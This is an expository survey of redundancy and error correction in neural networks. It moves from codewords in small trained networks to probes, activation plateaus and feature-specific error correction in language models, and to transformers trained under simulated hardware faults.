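Gibson's network received several tokens (roughly, words) mixed together at random strengths, and had to assign each of them equal probability. It learned a seemingly random set of positions for each token. Where the sets overlapped, or where a token was strong, the values in the mixture were too high, and the hidden layer reduced them to a narrow range. The output layer then scored each token by how many of its positions were on. The two layers used exactly the same positions.

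Occasionally the tokens in the mixture covered all the positions of another token. The network then gave that token about the same probability as the correct ones, without changing theirs much. If even one position was uncovered, the wrong token scored clearly lower. Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities came so close to equal, but the hidden layer removes unwanted variation, somewhat like a rounding layer.

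### Codes when neurons are plentiful

In both networks, features outnumber the available dimensions. Adler and colleagues found codewords even when there were enough neurons that features didn't have to share them. In this arrangement, which they call *feature channel coding*, all the inputs to a logical operation connect to the same set of neurons, and each of those neurons carries out the operation.

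One of their networks had 16 on-off inputs, 16 neurons and one yes-or-no output. They divided the inputs into eight pairs and trained the network to output yes if both inputs of any pair were on. Inputs 3 and 11 were one pair. After training, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons also had a negative offset, so it responded strongly only when both inputs were on.

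Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs but shared neurons 0 and 4. When both inputs were on, these two neurons pushed the output somewhat toward yes, though much less than the six neurons of a true pair did. Both inputs also activated neuron 3, which pushed the output toward no because its output weight was negative. For the true pair, inputs 3 and 11, neuron 3's two input weights had opposite signs and largely cancelled.

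With eight pairs and 16 neurons, each pair could have had its own neuron, with no interference. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent is more likely to find a solution with overlap because such solutions are far more numerous than ones without overlap. If they are right, a network can spread a feature over several neurons without any pressure to save space or resist damage.

They also measured how the codes changed as the task grew. The networks in this experiment had 32 inputs, and each *clause* required four particular inputs to be on. A neuron counted as coding for a clause if it had positive weights from all four of that clause's inputs and a positive weight to the output. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 coding neurons. If the signs of the weights had been random, each clause would have had only two or three.

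Adding clauses made the codes shorter. In a network with 32 neurons, about 16 count towards a yes, and each of those has positive weights from about half of the 32 inputs, giving about 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights in total. A neuron uses four of these weights for each clause it helps encode, so there is room for about 64 assignments of neurons to clauses, or two neurons per clause if there are 32 clauses. Errors began to build up at about this point, and the network showed no sign of switching to another method. How redundant a network looks may therefore depend on how much spare capacity its task leaves.

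### Solutions without short codewords

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The standard version had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Hänni and colleagues had built their sparse construction for the same task, but training produced a different solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

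As in the sparse construction, each weight takes one of two values. In a typical neuron, about three quarters of the weights are 0.1 and the rest are −0.25, so unlike in the sparse construction, neither value is zero. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on the signs of their weights on those inputs. The table shows the activation in each group, with an offset of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

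| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only first on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder averages each group, adds the first and last columns, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by four. The result is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The third active input adds noise, which the averaging reduces. Newgas estimates that this gives a smaller error than the sparse construction when few inputs are on, because each output uses all the neurons instead of only those connected to both inputs. Training produced this arrangement even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

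The patterns resemble the random vectors of hyperdimensional computing more than short codewords. Two inputs have weights of opposite sign on about 375 of the 1,000 neurons. When ten or more inputs were on, the network began to use other methods, particularly if it had few neurons. One of these methods added the two inputs together, which does not compute an AND.

Newgas also trained on squared error (specifically, its square root), but weighted the examples so that pairs with both inputs on counted as much as the far more common pairs with both off. Squared error alone therefore does not rule out sharing neurons. Whether a network can leave out some functions with little added error may matter more.

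A task can also have a shortcut that needs no code. *Computation in Superposition* describes networks that learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. A hand-built version used six neurons and assigned each athlete to three of them. A neuron activated when it received both a first name and a surname from its list, and the network accepted a name if three neurons activated. "Peyton Manning" activated three neurons, while "Peyton Ruth" activated only two.

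In a trained network of the same size, some neurons used this method and the others relied on subtraction. If "Peyton" has the value 2 and "Manning" has −2, "Peyton Manning" adds up to zero, while "Peyton Ruth" does not. Two neurons, one for each sign, can detect any nonzero sum, so they can handle any number of names as long as no first name or surname appears twice. The subtraction method has no redundancy and discards the athlete's identity.

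### Are learned codes better than random ones?

A random code already does well on the 100-feature task, so a good arrangement is not on its own evidence of anything learned. If a linear decoder reads F features from a smaller number of dimensions, d, the mean square of the false readings, relative to a correct reading of 1, is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For 100 features and 50 neurons, the minimum is 0.0101, so a typical false reading is about 10% of the true signal. When trained networks come close to this minimum, researchers have taken it as a sign that training finds efficient arrangements.

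*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that coming close to the minimum is a poor sign that a network has learned codewords. With the best linear decoder, networks trained on fourth powers came within 0.1% of the minimum, but untrained random codes of the same size came within 2%. How close a code comes depends only on how evenly the features share the available dimensions. Two identical copies of 50 perpendicular directions reach the minimum exactly, even though the coding distance between each feature and its duplicate is zero, so no decoder can tell them apart.

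A more demanding test measures how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes undetectable. A detector may compare any weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The table gives the average limit for networks with twice as many features as neurons. A limit of 4.5 means detection always works with four active features but fails in some cases with five.

| Neurons | Random code | Trained on fourth powers | Ratio |
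|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 1.18 |

Training improves the code by one to two active features, but the relative advantage shrinks as networks grow, possibly because all the networks trained for the same number of steps. Networks trained on squared error had a limit close to one active feature at every width, so some features became undetectable as soon as two were on.

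The same study examined 40 sets of directions from language models. Most came from *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few feature directions. All 40 had more interference than random directions would, with the excess ranging from about 0.5% to 20%. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the language model had learned. One possible reason is that related features have similar directions. The test cannot measure how often this causes errors on real inputs, because it uses only the directions and not which features occur together.

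### Interference or damage

An error-correcting code should also survive the loss of some symbols. The weights of these small networks are simple enough that a researcher can estimate the effect of deleting one neuron.

In the fourth-power network, the codewords are far enough apart to allow some error correction. Two codewords of five neurons that share at most two of them differ in at least six positions. With one feature on, a decoder that picked the nearest codeword could therefore correct up to two wrong neurons. A hundred codewords carry 6.6 bits, so the rate is about 13%.

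The network's own decoder instead adds up the activations of a feature's neurons, so deleting one of them lowers the output by roughly a fifth, from 81% of the correct value to about 66%. This happens to all 11 or so features that use the neuron, and nothing in the network rescales the output to compensate. In the naive solution, deleting a neuron would remove one feature completely and leave the others intact.

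The Bloom filter tolerates damage less well. Its extra positions prevent absent tokens from passing the test, but a stored token then depends on more positions. If one position were stuck at zero, the filter would reject every stored token that used it, just as it rejects an absent token that matches all but one position. The hand-built name network has the same weakness. Its threshold lies between two votes and three, so deleting any neuron would leave four of the eight athletes unrecognised.

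Deleting one neuron would barely affect Newgas's dense network. Deleting a random half of the neurons would lower its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.4, as in a hyperdimensional bundle.

The yes-or-no network of Adler and colleagues comes closest to correcting damage. If one of the six neurons that support the pair of inputs 3 and 11 were removed, the other five would probably be enough to give the right answer. But removing neuron 3, which counts against false pairs, could cause false alarms.

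Even there, the tolerance for deleted neurons depends on the input. The remaining neurons have to compensate for both the deletion and the interference between features, and each additional active feature adds interference. A deletion that is harmless with one active feature may therefore cause an error with three or four.

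## Signs of redundancy and error correction inside language models

Researchers found the codewords in the previous section by examining every weight of a small network. A language model has billions of weights and nobody has a full list of its features, so the evidence there is indirect. It comes from two easily confused kinds of measurement. One tests whether a layer holds the same information in several places, and the other tests whether later layers restore an activation pattern after it is disturbed.

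A network can have redundancy without error correction, and vice versa. Copies of a value do not help if the next layer reads only one of them, and a later layer can round 0.9 up to 1 even if no copies exist. To tolerate the loss of a neuron, a network needs both the copies and a decoder that uses them.

### Reading redundancy from a spectrum

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) used a method from neuroscience. They recorded a layer's activations on many inputs and computed the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvectors, called *principal components*, are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The *spectrum* is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. If 100 neurons carry ten independent values,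 with each value copied across ten neurons, the spectrum has ten large eigenvalues and ninety zeros. If all 100 neurons vary independently and equally, the spectrum is flat. Marshall and Kirchner therefore took a steep spectrum as a sign of redundancy.

Real spectra fall off roughly as a power law, with the nth eigenvalue proportional to n^α for some negative α. In an image network, α was just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and below −1 again near the output. Networks trained with random deletions of neurons had steeper spectra, as expected if they had learned to store information redundantly. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 in every layer. By this measure, GPT-2 XL's code is less redundant than the code in a mouse's visual cortex, where α is below −1.

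But while the spectrum can reveal neurons that are copies or weighted sums of others, it cannot detect many of the codes that engineers use. Suppose seven neurons hold a codeword of Hamming's seven-bit code, and all sixteen messages are equally likely. Any two of the seven bits are then statistically independent, so the spectrum is flat, just as for seven unrelated bits. The redundancy lies in the parity checks, which each involve four bits at once, while covariance compares only two neurons at a time.

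A steep spectrum can have causes other than a code, such as features that often occur together in the data. Part of the steepness is also present before training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted power laws to the spectra of transformer layers before and after training and found that training made them less steep.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, used eigenvalue spectra to measure how many more directions a model uses when its MLP layers are widened. They counted directions in two ways. The *hard rank* is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, so a few large eigenvalues dominate it. The *soft rank*, based on entropy, gives more weight to small eigenvalues. If one direction holds half the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, the hard rank is about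 4 and the soft rank is 20. In models with 70 to 250 million parameters, doubling the width of the MLP layers roughly doubled the soft rank but raised the hard rank by only about 30% to 50%, with a lot of scatter. Most of the added directions therefore had low variance, and Jha and Reagen conclude that much of the extra width is under-used.

A low-variance direction can still be important, however. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a 12-layer transformer with MLP units built to act as logical operations, such as "A and B". Zeroing any single "and" unit barely changed the model's predictions, but zeroing all of them roughly halved the probability the model typically gave to the correct next word. Many units may have been copies of one another, or each operation may have been spread over units that were all different.

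To tell these apart, the researchers removed the joint output of a layer's "and" units and added back only its r strongest patterns. In the first layer, four patterns restored 95% of the effect, and there were about 180 units for each distinct operation, so this layer relied on copying. Near the output, about 256 patterns were needed, and no single unit closely matched any one operation. In every layer, one pattern accounted for at least 74% of the variance, but in the second-to-last layer it restored less than 4% of the lost performance. Ranking patterns by variance would therefore have picked out the wrong part of that layer.

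Layers can also duplicate one another. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared the residual stream at different depths in sixteen language models. Some similarity is inevitable because each layer only adds to the stream. But the similarity was nearly always higher than it would be if each layer's addition were perpendicular to all earlier ones. This was mainly because the layers' outputs were correlated. Such overlap might let one layer compensate for another, but the correlation alone does not show that this happens.

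### Reading from a random subset

A more direct test discards some neurons and checks how much a decoder can read from the rest. The decoder is usually a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict some property of the input. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to image networks. In one network with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, a probe that read a random 20% of them came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe that read them all, on a task with ten classes of picture. Which neurons were in the 20% hardly mattered, and Nanda and colleagues called this *diffused redundancy*.

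The share of neurons needed to keep 90% of the full accuracy depended on the task. A tenth was enough for the task with ten classes, but another task with 100 classes needed half, and telling apart 102 kinds of flower needed four fifths. Once the subset was large enough, k random neurons did about as well as the first k principal components.

This result can occur even if no neuron copies another. The average activations of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. If every neuron responds to a different mixture of those nine dimensions, 400 neurons are far more than a probe needs to recover them. The layer is redundant for distinguishing the ten classes, but it may have little redundancy for a task that needs all of its dimensions.

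Redundancy in language models also depends on the task. Many systems represent a passage of text as an *embedding*, a single vector that they can compare with the vectors of other passages. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping only the first quarter of an embedding's dimensions barely reduces performance. For classifying and clustering texts, even 0.5% of the dimensions nearly preserved performance. The embeddings for these two tasks also varied along fewer directions than those for searching a collection of documents.

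Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, removed a random half of the dimensions from the embeddings of six models, and performance on 26 tasks fell by less than 10% on average. They suggest that random removal does little harm because it takes out helpful and harmful dimensions together. They found many dimensions whose removal slightly improved performance, including 430 of 1,024 in one model. Correlation between dimensions did not seem to explain the result, because two models' dimensions became less correlated during training while the drop from halving their embeddings stayed about the same.

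A simpler explanation may be that the similarity of two embeddings is a sum over all their dimensions, and a random half of a long sum gives a good estimate of the whole. A hyperdimensional bundle tolerates losing half its components for the same reason, though it contains no copies or harmful components.

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the final activations of two language models, just before the read-out that chooses the next word. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must solve in writing.

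| | MMLU, intact | MMLU, half removed | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 58–59% | 76% | about 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 71% | 77% | 1–5% |

On a multiple-choice question, the model ranks a few options once, but a written solution may require it to choose a hundred words, each from its whole vocabulary. If the deletion made it pick a wrong word 5% of the time, fewer than one solution in a hundred would be free of errors. Activations can therefore look highly redundant on one benchmark and show almost no redundancy on another. Because no layer comes after the deletion, this experiment tests how the information is spread but not whether the network can restore it.

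Some information is also less evenly spread than these results suggest. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on small random sets of neurons can detect whether a sentence is grammatical. Probes on selected neurons did better, and their advantage grew as the sets got smaller. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough for good results. In a bundle of random vectors, all neurons would be about equally informative.

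### Readable is not the same as used

After some neurons are deleted, researchers can train a new probe on those that remain, but the network's later layers have fixed weights and can't adapt. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two neurons both carry the value y. If a researcher deletes the neuron that a probe reads, a new probe can read y from the other one. Whether the network still works depends on which neuron its next layer reads.

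Jiang tested this on small networks that kept track of some quantity while reading a sequence, such as how deeply the current brackets are nested. Jiang trained a probe for the quantity, deleted the direction the probe used, and trained a second probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the second probe scored within two percentage points of the first. On the bracket task, the second probe could still read the depth perfectly, but deleting that one direction made a transformer lose close to a third of its accuracy because its later layers could not make full use of the remaining information.

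On another task, reporting whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, deleting one direction did almost no harm. This could mean that the networks did not use the information or that they had other ways to read it. Jiang therefore kept deleting directions until no linear probe could find the answer or the number of deletions reached a limit. In most cases the networks then lost nearly all of their accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions barely reduced it. This suggests that these networks depended on the information but not on any single direction.

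Probes can also miss information that a network uses. In one run, the second kind of deletion reduced a new probe to chance accuracy but did not affect the network at all. The network presumably relied on something that a linear probe cannot detect in that layer.

### Activation plateaus

To test whether a network restores disturbed activations, researchers change an activation and see how later layers respond. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) did this in GPT-2 small. They took an activation from an early layer, rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length, and ran the rest of the model. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, where the random component is 64% as long as the whole vector. When they started from an artificial random vector instead of a real activation, the output changed much sooner. They called the region of little change around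 a real activation an *activation plateau*.

Many ablations would leave the vector within a plateau of this size. If all 768 coordinates were about equally large, setting one to zero would rotate the vector by only 2 degrees, while zeroing half of them would rotate it by 45 degrees.

Error correction could explain the plateau. A random disturbance is spread over all 768 dimensions, so it typically adds only about 4% of its length to the reading of any one feature. If later layers filter out such weak readings, as they must in a network that computes in superposition, the disturbance disappears. If this explanation is right, a disturbance concentrated on a few features should affect the output at a smaller size.

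Heimersheim and Mendel's results seemed to confirm this prediction. Rotating an activation towards another real activation, which should change fewer features by larger amounts, had an effect at smaller angles than rotating it towards a random direction. But Heimersheim later became less confident in this comparison, because further work suggested that the choice of baseline could explain much of the difference. A commenter also argued that any model that behaves sensibly and represents features as directions would give similar results, even without superposition. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, though perhaps not the form superposition theory describes.

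### One direction against a mixture of two

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) developed a more specific test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Some directions may affect a model strongly for reasons unrelated to features, so the test compares each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. If later layers apply a threshold to each feature separately, a disturbance split between two features should have to be larger to exceed a threshold than one concentrated on either feature.

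The main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B and worked as follows:

1. Take the activation at the last word of a short text, in an early layer. The researchers used 30 such texts.
2. Choose two candidate feature directions, and make them perpendicular to each other and to the activation.
3. Mix them in proportions cos φ and sin φ, so that φ = 0 gives the first direction, 90 degrees the second, and 45 degrees an equal mixture.
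4. Rotate the activation towards the mixture by an angle α, keeping its length constant, and run the remaining layers.
5. Measure how far the residual stream has moved at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over the 30 texts.
6. Find the smallest α at which this movement reaches a threshold. The threshold is half the maximum response to the first or the second direction alone, whichever is lower.

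If α₁ and α₂ are the threshold angles for the two pure directions, the researchers fit the exponent p in

(sin α × cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α × sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

With p = 2 the points form an ellipse, and a mixture breaks through as easily as a pure direction after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction. With a larger p the curve bulges outwards, and it approaches a square as p grows because each direction has its own independent threshold. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an equal mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large a push as a pure direction, measured by sin α. This factor is 1 for p = 2 and approaches 1.41 for large p.

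The experiments tested three kinds of candidate features. The first kind consisted of 33 *contrastive* directions, each the average difference between activations on matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These directions covered concepts such as gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The second kind came from a sparse autoencoder. The third, called MELBO, came from a search for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

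The controls were random directions, principal components, and averages of differences between unrelated texts. The averages are the strictest control because they differ from a contrastive direction only in that the texts share no concept. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the mean exponent.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
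|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences of unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The effect is small but consistent. The contrastive directions gave similar results in five other models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Across all the models, layers, thresholds and text sources tested, the mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63. As the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

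### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

The fit assumes a simple model of how later layers respond. Each feature i has a direction fᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the response to a disturbance v depends on the sum of wᵢ × |fᵢ · v|^p over all features. With p = 2, this sum is a quadratic form, so a single matrix describes it completely. That matrix has only as many independent eigenvectors as the layer has dimensions. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the matrix cannot identify them all.

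In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, a disturbance of length 1 along one feature gives readings of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, whose squares add up to 2.5. The squares add up to 2.5 for every other direction in the plane too, so a response that depends only on this sum cannot favour features over mixtures of them. Unequal weights do not solve the problem, because some mixtures of the heavily weighted features would then produce a larger response than the lightly weighted features do. With p above 2, one strong reading counts for more than several weak ones with the same sum of squares, so this limit no longer applies.

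This kind of error correction therefore requires an exponent above 2, but such an exponent does not show that a model favours more directions than it has dimensions. The contrastive experiment covered only 33 directions, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on an artificial network whose true features are known. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which are on at a time. Its neurons apply tanh³, which almost eliminates weak signals by turning an input of 0.1 into an output of about 0.001. The true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to an extra push of 12% to 15%. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true ones gave lower exponents, between 2.3 and 2.6.

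The values measured in language models are therefore consistent with true features that have a higher exponent and candidate directions that are slightly off. But the artificial network has only two layers, features that are either on or off, and an unusual activation function. The researchers don't rely much on its exact numbers.

### Other explanations for the plateaus

Plateaus may have a cause other than error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training could simply make a model robust around the activations it usually encounters, so that small changes to them have little effect. Even then, the difference between the candidate features and the controls would show that the model processes the candidates in a special way.

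Alternatively, real activations may lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the layer, and later layers may push a disturbed activation back towards it. This would restore the activation without requiring features to be fixed directions that mean the same thing everywhere in activation space. The decoder would be more like one that moves a set of grid-cell phases back to the nearest valid position than one that applies a threshold to each feature.

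The exponent is also not a reliable way to discover features. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest possible exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

These tests also provide little evidence about the effects of missing neurons. If an ablation removes a strong reading that the model needs, a threshold that blocks weak readings cannot restore it unless the same information also reaches later layers by another route.

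### Recovery from damaged text

That other route may be the text itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions put to five language models, and the models often still answered correctly. They also trained small transformers on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and tested them on sequences with some numbers wrong or missing.

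These constant-step sequences are already codewords of an error-correcting code. Two different ones can agree in at most one place, so sequences of 40 numbers have a minimum distance of 39, and a decoder could correct any 19 wrong numbers. Any two correct numbers and their positions determine the rest, so the network does not have to add redundancy. Ordinary text is less constrained, but the other words in a sentence often make it clear which word is missing.

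To see where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck ran a model on damaged text and replaced its activations at some positions with those from the undamaged text. In the first layer of a ten-layer transformer, replacing the activation at a damaged position changed the score of the right answer about twenty times as much as replacing one at an undamaged position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and near the end almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The larger language models followed the same pattern, though the switch happened at a different depth for each task.

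When a model failed to recover, its internal response to the damage was also less regular. A linear approximation predicted the effect of a small step towards the damaged activation about equally well whether or not the model recovered. For the full step, the approximation's error was about eight times as large when the model failed to recover. This would fit a model that handles disturbances well near its usual activations and poorly farther from them.

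Garg and Beck distinguish this recovery from how models compensate for removed internal components, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. If a researcher deletes a component that recorded, at one position, that a text is in French, a later attention head may get the same information from any of the other French words.

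## Training under faults: when networks learn to protect themselves

Developers normally train language models on hardware that almost never produces errors. Training rewards correct predictions but not resistance to damage, so any protection the models have is a by-product. Researchers can test more directly whether networks can learn error-correcting codes by making parts of the networks fail during training.

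### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Coding theory usually assumes that the decoder works perfectly. In a machine made of unreliable parts, the parts that correct errors also fail. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) showed that such a machine can still be reliable if its parts don't fail too often.

The simplest scheme runs three copies of a computation and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the component that counts the votes fails with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability

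ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1%, one vote reduces an error rate of 5% to 1.7%, and further rounds bring it down to just over 1%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last component still has a 1% chance of failing. If ε is 1/6 or more, each round makes the result less reliable, until it is no better than a coin toss. This critical value, below which voting can control errors, is a *fault threshold*.

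Tripling the machine at every step is impractical, since a 160-step computation would need about 10⁷⁶ components. Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as a 0 if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes majority votes in groups of three, which turns a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong into one with about 3% wrong. The shuffling keeps errors from collecting in the same groups, where they would form a majority.

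For a version built from a single type of logic gate, the threshold is a gate failure rate of about 1.1%. If the gates fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 wires in two or three out of ten billion.

These bundles are a repetition code, and their overhead grows with the size of the machine. A machine that performs ten times as many operations needs wider bundles, because each operation must fail a tenth as often to keep the whole machine equally reliable. Gacs's *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* puts the total at roughly N log N unreliable components to replace N perfect ones, so the share of components doing useful work slowly falls towards zero as N grows.

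*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* uses the grid code to extend von Neumann's result to neurons with graded outputs. Zlokapa and colleagues consider connections that fail and transmit nothing, and random noise in every neuron's output. Repetition works well against failed connections but, as in a population average, reduces graded noise only slowly. Their networks instead store each number as a set of phases, as grid-cell modules do. Noisy neurons decode the phases, apply the next step of the computation and encode the result again, which keeps errors from building up.

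Zlokapa and colleagues prove that such a network can compute any logical formula as reliably as required, provided that both kinds of fault stay below fixed thresholds. They estimate that with ten modules and 3,000 copies of each, the network could tolerate faults as severe as those of real neurons, including connections that fail half the time. But the number of neurons needed for N logic gates grows roughly as N log N, so the overhead per gate increases with size, as it does in von Neumann's machine. They also design the weights rather than train them, so the proof does not show that training would find such a network.

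### Language models trained with faults

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of transformers on simulated faulty hardware. The models came in 16 sizes, from 8 million to 930 million parameters. In the large matrix multiplications of the attention and MLP layers, each block of four weights dropped to zero with probability p, except in two of the attention steps, where the faults hit activations instead. The residual stream, the read-out and other minor operations had no faults. The researchers tried 17 values of p between 0 and 0.2 and drew a new random pattern of faults for every piece of text.

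The simulation imitates a proposed chip that saves energy by running at a low voltage, which causes arithmetic errors. The chip would carry extra remainders through each calculation, which serve as a check much as an additional grid-cell module does, and discard any group of four products that failed the check. This replaces an error of any size with a zero, but later layers receive no information about which products are missing. The effect is like a zero ablation of random weights in every layer at once.

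A *fault-hardened* model is trained and used at the same fault rate. McCourt and colleagues measured the effect of the faults by asking how large a fault-free model would have to be to predict text equally well. The *effective capacity* is that size divided by the fault-hardened model's actual size. If a fault-hardened model with 500 million parameters predicts text as well as a fault-free one with 200 million, its effective capacity is 0.4. Effective capacity is analogous to a code's rate, since it is the share of the model left for useful work.

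How effective capacity changes with size should depend on the kind of protection. A larger model performs more operations that can fail, so if it relied on repetition, it would need more copies of each value, as von Neumann's machine does, and its effective capacity would fall steadily towards zero. With a good code, the overhead would be a fixed proportion of the model, and the effective capacity would approach a constant above zero.

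The measured capacity first fell with size and then, beyond a critical size, began to rise. For ordinary models, the part of the loss (the prediction error) that depends on size follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With faults, McCourt and colleagues had to add a curved term:

size-dependent loss = exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = ln(N / 40 million)

and N is the number of parameters. Fault-free models have α₂ = 0. Raising the fault rate lowers α₁, so each increase in size initially helps less than it would without faults. It also raises α₂, which makes the loss fall faster at larger sizes. Solving for the fault-free model with the same loss gives

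ln(effective capacity) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

a parabola with its lowest point at n = c₁/(2c₂). At high fault rates, α₂ stopped rising while α₁ kept falling, which suggests that the models' ability to compensate has a limit. Fault-hardened models also needed more training data than fault-free ones, and the ratio grew with both the fault rate and the length of training.

### How strong is the evidence for a good code?

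McCourt and colleagues interpret the recovery as a strong sign that the models learn good codes. Simple repetition would not produce it, because its overhead grows with size. The recovery also appears in the measured losses once they subtract the estimated effect of limited training data, so it does not depend on their choice of formula. They conjecture that, below some threshold fault rate, effective capacity stays above a fixed positive value however large the model is.

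Loss curves are only indirect evidence of a code. The researchers did not examine the models' weights or activations for codewords, so nobody knows how far apart the activation patterns are or whether later layers restore damaged ones. They have released the trained models, so others could check.

Larger models could also resist faults better simply because their layers are wider. Suppose a neuron adds up equal contributions from n inputs, and each block of four inputs has a 10% chance of dropping out. The total then varies by about 4% from one fault pattern to the next if n is 256, but by only 2% if n is 1,024. Features spread over many neurons, like the items in a hyperdimensional bundle, would benefit from this averaging even if no layer moved damaged activations back to a codeword. Such a network could also have a constant overhead. For example, the layer of random directions described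 earlier can lose half its neurons if it is twice as wide as necessary, whatever its size.

The size of the recovery is uncertain too. The capacity estimates are for unlimited training data, but models of the six largest sizes received at most 20 tokens per parameter, while smaller models received up to 320. McCourt and colleagues also kept training settings conservative, because better tuning improved the large models slightly but made the scaling laws less regular. If poor tuning held back the large fault-free models more than the fault-hardened ones, it would exaggerate the recovery.

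The fitted curve also cannot continue indefinitely. An upward parabola eventually rises above an effective capacity of 1, which would mean that a model with faults outperforms an equally large one without them. Effective capacity at large sizes depends on the *loss floor*, the prediction error that remains even for an infinitely large model because text is partly unpredictable. If faults raise this floor even slightly, a fault-free model of some fixed size will do at least as well as any fault-hardened model, however large, and effective capacity will fall towards zero in proportion to 1/N. If faults don't raise the floor, effective capacity could level off near 1.

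Even the largest models in the study were too far above the floor to distinguish these cases, so McCourt and colleagues assumed the same floor for every fault rate. They estimate that extending the experiment to about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used.

### Models trained without faults

The study also tested *fault-blind* models, which were trained without faults and exposed to them only afterwards. McCourt and colleagues used models with 50 million parameters and varied the amount of training data by a factor of about 100, with eight models for each amount. More data normally improves predictions, but the improvement shrank as the fault rate rose, and at high enough rates the models trained on more data did worse than those trained on less.

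Faults damaged the models' predictions partly by making them less confident, spreading probability over more of the possible next words. If this were the only effect, rescaling the word scores would repair it. McCourt and colleagues therefore found the rescaling that best matched the damaged predictions and measured the remaining difference. Even by this measure, fault-blind models lost capacity quickly, and those with more training lost it faster. Fault-hardened models lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one they had trained with.

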